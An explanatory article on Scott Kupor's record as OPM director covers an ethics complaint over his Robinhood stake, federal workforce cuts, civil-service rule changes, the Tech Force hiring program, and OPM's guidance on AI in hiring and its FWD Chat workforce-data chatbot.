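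A violation of section 208 would still be hard to prove. CREW has evidence that Kupor promoted Robinhood's role, but not that he chose the company, and much of the complaint consists of questions about who did. The partners provide training and mentors, nominate some of their employees for government posts, and agree to consider hiring people who finish the program. This might not predictably move the share price of a company as large as Robinhood. The impartiality complaint is stronger, because an official who publicly praises a company while owning more than $1 million of its stock invites the doubt that the regulation is meant to prevent. He could have avoided the problem by selling the shares before the launch or leaving the partnerships to someone else.

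By early December 2026, no finding or public reply from the inspector general had come to light.

### The wider dispute

Kupor's case is one of many. ProPublica published disclosure records for more than 1,500 Trump appointees and reported that Trump had rescinded his predecessor's ethics order on his first day back in office. The order had required appointees to pledge to stay out of matters involving their former employers for two years. Public Citizen's *Trump’s Billionaire Boys Club* counted at least 57 people in the administration who might have $100 million or more, and listed OPM among their agencies.

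Walter Shaub, who directed OGE from 2013 to 2017, told NOTUS that appointees of both parties used to trade much less while in office. He called letting them trade "a recipe for disaster" because the public cannot tell whether an official made a decision for the country or for his portfolio. Shaub was criticizing the administration's standards in general, and his point applies even to officials who break no law.

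Kupor says his post does not decide matters of interest to his old firm. This is convincing for most of OPM's work, since the agency does not regulate startups or cryptocurrency, and how the government processes pensions has little to do with the value of a venture fund. It is less convincing for Tech Force. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had assigned Kupor to make it easier for people to move between companies and government, and the companies most eager for such exchanges are often the kind that Andreessen Horowitz backs. The firm has invested in Coinbase, Databricks, xAI and OpenAI, all of which he named on TBPN as partners.

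It is harder to establish which of these companies his own funds still held at the time. Officials who own part of a qualifying investment fund do not have to list what the fund owns, and Kupor claimed this exception for his carried interest. CREW asked the inspector general to find out whether he had a financial interest in any of the other partners.

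## What has he done as director of OPM?

Kupor took over an agency that was already shrinking. In an interview published by the Denver Gazette as *New OPM director takes gentler approach to streamlining the federal bureaucracy*, he said he planned to cut OPM from nearly 3,000 employees to 2,000, mostly without layoffs. On July 25, 2025, he wrote that 760 OPM employees had already chosen deferred resignation, under which they agreed to leave but were paid until a later date. OPM had also cut 129 jobs through a reduction in force, the legal procedure for laying off federal employees. Most of this must have been settled before he arrived, since he had taken his oath only 11 days earlier.

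The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that OPM lost 1,052 people, or 35 percent of its staff, between December 2024 and March 2026 (GAO 2026). More than half of those who left had at least 11 years of service. The director's office grew by 23 positions, or 79 percent. Kupor had opened his July 2025 post with a commitment to transparency, but when GAO asked OPM for the reasons for the staffing changes and their expected costs and benefits, OPM provided no documents, refused to meet and left written questions unanswered.

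Kupor continued cutting OPM's staff in July 2026, when the agency reopened deferred resignation to its healthcare and insurance employees, as Heckman (2026) reported in *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*.

### The wider cuts

In August 2025 Kupor predicted that the civilian workforce would fall from 2.4 million to 2.1 million by the end of the year, according to WTOP's *New OPM director estimates 300,000 federal job cuts this year* (2025). That December he put the year's departures at 317,000. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) gives his breakdown:

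- 129,000 through what OPM called routine attrition
- 21,000 through early retirement or buyouts
- 17,000 through reductions in force
- about 7,000 through other involuntary departures

Subtraction leaves about 143,000 for deferred resignation. OPM has published both a higher figure, 154,000, and a later, lower one, 139,928.

OPM counted 68,000 new hires against the 317,000 departures, for a net loss of about 249,000. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports a similar drop of almost 256,000 at 22 large agencies, although it counts many more people both leaving and joining. OPM called this the largest workforce reduction in American history. But a later Just the News article, *Federal workforce down 340,000 under Trump, nearing Clinton-era record, jobs data show*, found that the jobs lost since January 2025 had still not passed the Clinton-era cuts.

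Kupor stresses that over 90 percent of the departures were voluntary or routine. That is legally true, but when OPM launched deferred resignation by email in January 2025, it warned employees that it could not promise their jobs would last. Some who accepted were presumably trying to avoid a layoff.

He did not design that offer, which around 154,000 people had reportedly accepted by the month he took office. He also had no part in the mass firing of probationary employees. In September 2025 Judge Alsup confirmed his finding that OPM had directed those firings unlawfully, but this time he did not order reinstatement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules*. "I cannot force people to lay people off," Kupor said in an interview quoted in The Hill's *Trump admin likely to shed 300K workers in 2025*. He expected to have to persuade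 cabinet secretaries instead.

He has also conceded that the resignations went too far at some agencies. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Chief Says Resignations Cut Too Deep for Some Agencies*, he said that agencies had reversed some of them. He would not say how many, but called the number "very small" compared with the roughly 150,000 people who took the offer.

In August 2026, the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on improving government, matched 20,557 later hires to jobs that people had left under the program. OPM replied in *Last Year’s Workforce Reductions Were Real* that this was only 14.7 percent of participants, and probably an overestimate because the job categories were so broad. OPM is right that most of the people who left were not replaced. But the government still paid people for months not to work, and if the Partnership's matching is even roughly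 right, it then filled thousands of the same kinds of jobs.

In *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, the data scientist Haddad (2026) found that federal employees were again leaving at about the usual rate through August 2026, while hiring was about a quarter below normal. Some offices had much larger hiring shortfalls. The Department of Veterans Affairs had hired six disability claims examiners, compared with about 1,000 in a typical January to August.

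### The "five things" emails

Kupor broke most clearly with DOGE over the weekly email requiring federal employees to list five things they had done. Musk started it in February 2025 with a weekend message that surprised even department heads. In July Kupor called the handling of the replies "very manual" and "not efficient", and on August 5 OPM withdrew the guidance telling workers to comply. He said managers were responsible for knowing what their staff were doing and had other ways to find out.

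The decision was sensible and easy to make. Many agencies had already stopped asking for the emails (Alper, 2025), and Musk had left the government and fallen out with Trump. Kupor also told FedScoop in July that no DOGE staff were working at OPM or using its data.

### Ratings and job protections

Kupor has spent more of his effort on permanent rules. At his hearing he had complained that managers rated almost nobody below average. OPM has since limited the two highest ratings to 30 percent of senior executives, and in early 2026 it proposed dropping its ban on similar limits for other employees. Kupor wants limits to make managers choose, since bonuses mean little when most people qualify. But limits also force managers of strong teams to mark down good work. That is hard to reconcile with the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which tells agencies to judge performance by objective criteria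 as far as they can.

Unions sued in August 2026 over two OPM regulations, one on performance management and one on "suitability", the test of whether someone's conduct makes them fit for federal work. They argue that both violate the 1978 act and that OPM is asserting, in Government Executive's words, "plenary" authority over federal firing. The suitability rule, first proposed in June 2025, was meant to let OPM direct an agency to remove a current employee for serious misconduct. The argument for it is that agencies are slow to act, but it would weaken Kupor's assurance to senators that agencies do the firing.

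In June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 career employees in policy jobs into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which removes most of their protection against dismissal. Supporters argue that an elected president needs to be able to remove officials who obstruct his policies. Opponents fear that officials will stop giving unwelcome advice, or that a president will fire them for their politics. OPM says the category does not allow political loyalty tests. Kupor told an interviewer that agencies could now remove these people "effectively at will", meaning without showing cause. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint*, which challenges the policy, quotes the remark.

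OPM has also proposed to hear appeals from laid-off employees itself, instead of the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate body. It says this would be more efficient. Under the plan, the agency that writes the layoff rules would also judge complaints about layoffs. GAO noted that OPM's merit system and compliance office had lost 41 percent of its staff.

In March 2025, before Kupor arrived, Trump ended collective bargaining at many agencies on national security grounds, and OPM helped carry out the order. In a post on its legal victories, OPM argued that presidents have long had broad discretion in this area. The unions called the order retaliation for their lawsuits against the administration.

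### Hiring rules and the "loyalty question"

Kupor's changes to hiring have drawn less opposition. Federal applicants have often rated their own skills on a questionnaire, which rewards people who overrate themselves. OPM wants to test them instead. For 44 years, a court order had barred the government from using a general entrance exam because of the exam's effect on minority applicants. In the summer of 2025, the original plaintiff and several advocacy groups agreed to end the order. OPM is also replacing the "rule of three", a 19th-century policy that limited managers to the three highest-ranked candidates. The Miami Herald reported that the change would give managers more qualified people to choose from.

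The Biden administration also favored hiring by skills, and Axios' *White House sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy* (2025) described much of OPM's May 2025 hiring plan as bipartisan. But the plan, which OPM issued two months before Kupor took office, also included four essay questions, one of which asked applicants how they would help advance Trump's policies and executive orders.

Three unions sued in November 2025, calling this a loyalty test. OPM answered that the question was optional and that nobody could base a hiring decision on political beliefs. That leaves it unclear why an agency would want the answer from a crane operator or an air traffic control specialist, two of the jobs Judge George O'Toole mentioned when he blocked the question on September 11, 2026. He found that it probably violated applicants' free speech rights, according to *US judge blocks Trump administration’s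 ‘loyalty’ question for job applicants* (Raymond, 2026). The unions' lawyers counted more than 70,000 job postings that had included the question.

The order was preliminary, and it did not stop agencies from considering answers they already had. Two weeks later, OPM introduced a question that was more about following instructions than politics, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*. Kupor's agency had kept using the original question for 14 months after he took over, though he did not write it.

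### The shutdown layoffs

The administration also largely failed to carry out layoffs during the government shutdown of October and November 2025. Agencies began sending notices on October 10 and had sent at least 4,100 by the end of the month. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, expected the total to exceed 10,000. Federal judge Susan Illston froze the layoffs, finding that they appeared to be "for the purpose of political retribution", as Poritz and Kullgren (2025) reported in *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Paused Again by California Judge*. The law that ended the shutdown on November 12 reversed the layoffs and barred new ones until January 30, 2026.

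Some agencies went ahead with layoffs they had begun before the shutdown, arguing that the law did not cover them. Illston disagreed in December and ordered several agencies to withdraw layoff notices. The government dropped its appeal on January 2. It won a smaller dispute a week later, when Illston let a group of earlier State Department notices stand, calling the question "a very close call," according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Layoff Notices Can Remain in Effect, Judge Says* (2026).

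Vought was the public face of these layoffs, and his office was the lead defendant. Kupor's own part in them is less clear.

### Tech Force

Tech Force, the subject of the CREW complaint, is meant to recruit about 1,000 early-career technologists into government for two years. OPM collects applications and assesses candidates centrally, then refers them to agencies for hiring. It is looking for skills in AI, software engineering and data science. Most recruits enter at GS-13 or GS-14, near the top of the government's 15-grade pay scale, with salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Kupor hoped the program would also become a model for central hiring elsewhere in government.

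OPM aimed to make all 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026, but it only began offering candidates to agencies around April. By late May agencies had hired 180 to 200 people, and 10 of them had started work. About 60 were working in June. On November 17 Kupor said the program was "going really well" and had "just about 500 engineers" in place, as FedScoop reported in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

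The central process seems to have sped up finding candidates more than getting them started in their jobs. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that bringing on new people still took too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval program for cloud services, blamed veterans' preference, the legal advantage former service members get in federal hiring. He was temporarily put on leave after posting this on LinkedIn. OPM's spokesperson said agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the program would reach its goal. Kupor now plans versions of the program for particular departments, modeled on NASA Force, which began in March.

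Critics point out that the administration had just got rid of many of the kind of workers it now wants. DOGE gutted the US Digital Corps, which recruited young technologists, and 18F, a team that helped agencies improve their software. GAO found that OPM's technology office had shrunk by 49 percent in two years and 41 percent of OPM's staff under 30 had left by March 2026. OPM's inspector general warned that the loss of technical staff, together with the hiring freeze, could cause the health insurance program for postal workers to fail.

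Asked whether layoffs sometimes go too far, Kupor said this was "not a surprising outcome, unfortunately". In Nextgov's *How Trump's OPM director wants to attract tech talent* (2025), he added that leaders do their best with the information they have, and that even OPM would probably need to rehire in some areas. He told Fortune that Tech Force builds on earlier programs and works at a larger scale. That may prove true, but the government first closed those programs and so lost people who already knew its systems.

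He also wants agencies to advertise on Handshake, a job site for students, and to share lists of qualified applicants, so that someone who narrowly misses one job hears about another. Nextgov's *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (2026) similarly noted that agencies did both under Biden.

Kupor thinks the government should stop pitching young people a 40-year career, because he believes nobody under 30 plans more than two or three years ahead. But in a 2024 Handshake survey, graduating students named job stability as the factor most likely to make them apply for a job. Michelle Amante of the Partnership for Public Service warned in April 2025 that the mass firings had damaged that appeal, and that government would "lose Generation Z".

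Kupor has kept trying to recruit young people. In August 2026 OPM set a goal that at least a third of hires from outside government should be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). In November he toured colleges with the transportation secretary. OPM's argument is that 44 percent of federal employees are over 50, which would be a good reason to recruit young people under any administration.

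### AI in hiring

On August 27, 2026, Kupor sent agencies a memo urging them to use more AI in hiring. He warned that failing to adopt it might be harming the "efficiency and quality" of the process. OPM believed agencies were holding back because they were too cautious about a White House policy on "high-impact" AI. The policy requires agencies to test a high-impact tool before using it, assess its likely effects and watch for harm afterward. It presumes that a tool is high-impact if it serves as "a principal basis" for a decision about someone's federal employment.

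FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) lists four uses that OPM thinks usually escape these requirements:

- writing job announcements
- evaluating applicants
- reviewing files before a job offer
- analyzing hiring metrics

OPM reasons that if an official independently checks the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision, so the AI is not its principal basis.

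Software that evaluates applicants is more likely to draw objections than software that drafts job announcements. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer guidance but called evaluating applicants the "most striking example" of what worried him. An AI tool could summarize a candidate and recommend for or against hiring, and still avoid the required safeguards.

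His objection is strong. OPM's reasoning works if officials review each case themselves, but agencies want these tools largely because reading hundreds of applications takes so long. An official who reads only the summaries of the top 20 candidates has not independently reviewed the other 300. Testing the tool beforehand would be one way to find out whether it wrongly ranks good applicants low, but OPM has told agencies that they don't have to do this in most cases. They may still do so, and Kupor reminds them in his memo that labeling a tool high-impact does not prohibit its use.

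### A chatbot for workforce data

OPM released an AI tool, FWD Chat, on October 7, 2026. Anyone can ask it about the federal workforce, such as the average salary in each state. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, turns the question into a database query, runs it on OPM's personnel records and describes the result. Users can open the query to check how it produced the answer, which is a good safeguard against made-up numbers. OPM built the tool in about three months.

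Gabe Menchaca, who worked on workforce policy in the Biden White House, called OPM's beta chatbot "a great step forward for usability" in FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). The chatbot cannot yet combine different data tables. Bernhard Kluger, an Obama-era OPM official, found that it also could not provide the number of probationary employees the government fired in 2025, one of the most disputed numbers of that year.

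On December 1, OPM took two of its public workforce dashboards offline. A spokesperson said this was a precaution while the agency reviewed the underlying data and how much of it people could access, according to Heckman (2026), *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*.

### What AI might do to federal jobs

Kupor has been enthusiastic about AI since his first weeks in office, when he discussed it with Semafor in Talcott's *Q&A* (2025). He mostly talks about it as a reason to hire. He told Fortune that the government needs people with "modern AI understanding," as well as software developers and data scientists.

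His most specific account of how automation affects existing jobs concerns the staff who process federal pensions. In his July 2025 post, he wrote that engineers were automating more of this work, and that OPM had therefore reduced the team, though by less than other teams, to reflect "the anticipated efficiency gains". So OPM cut the jobs before the software had replaced the work. Retirements then surged as people left the government, and OPM told GAO that it had responded by expanding the team. Even so, the retirement office was 16 percent smaller in fiscal 2026 than two years earlier. OPM's budget request for 2027 similarly proposes AI tools for offices that have already lost staff.
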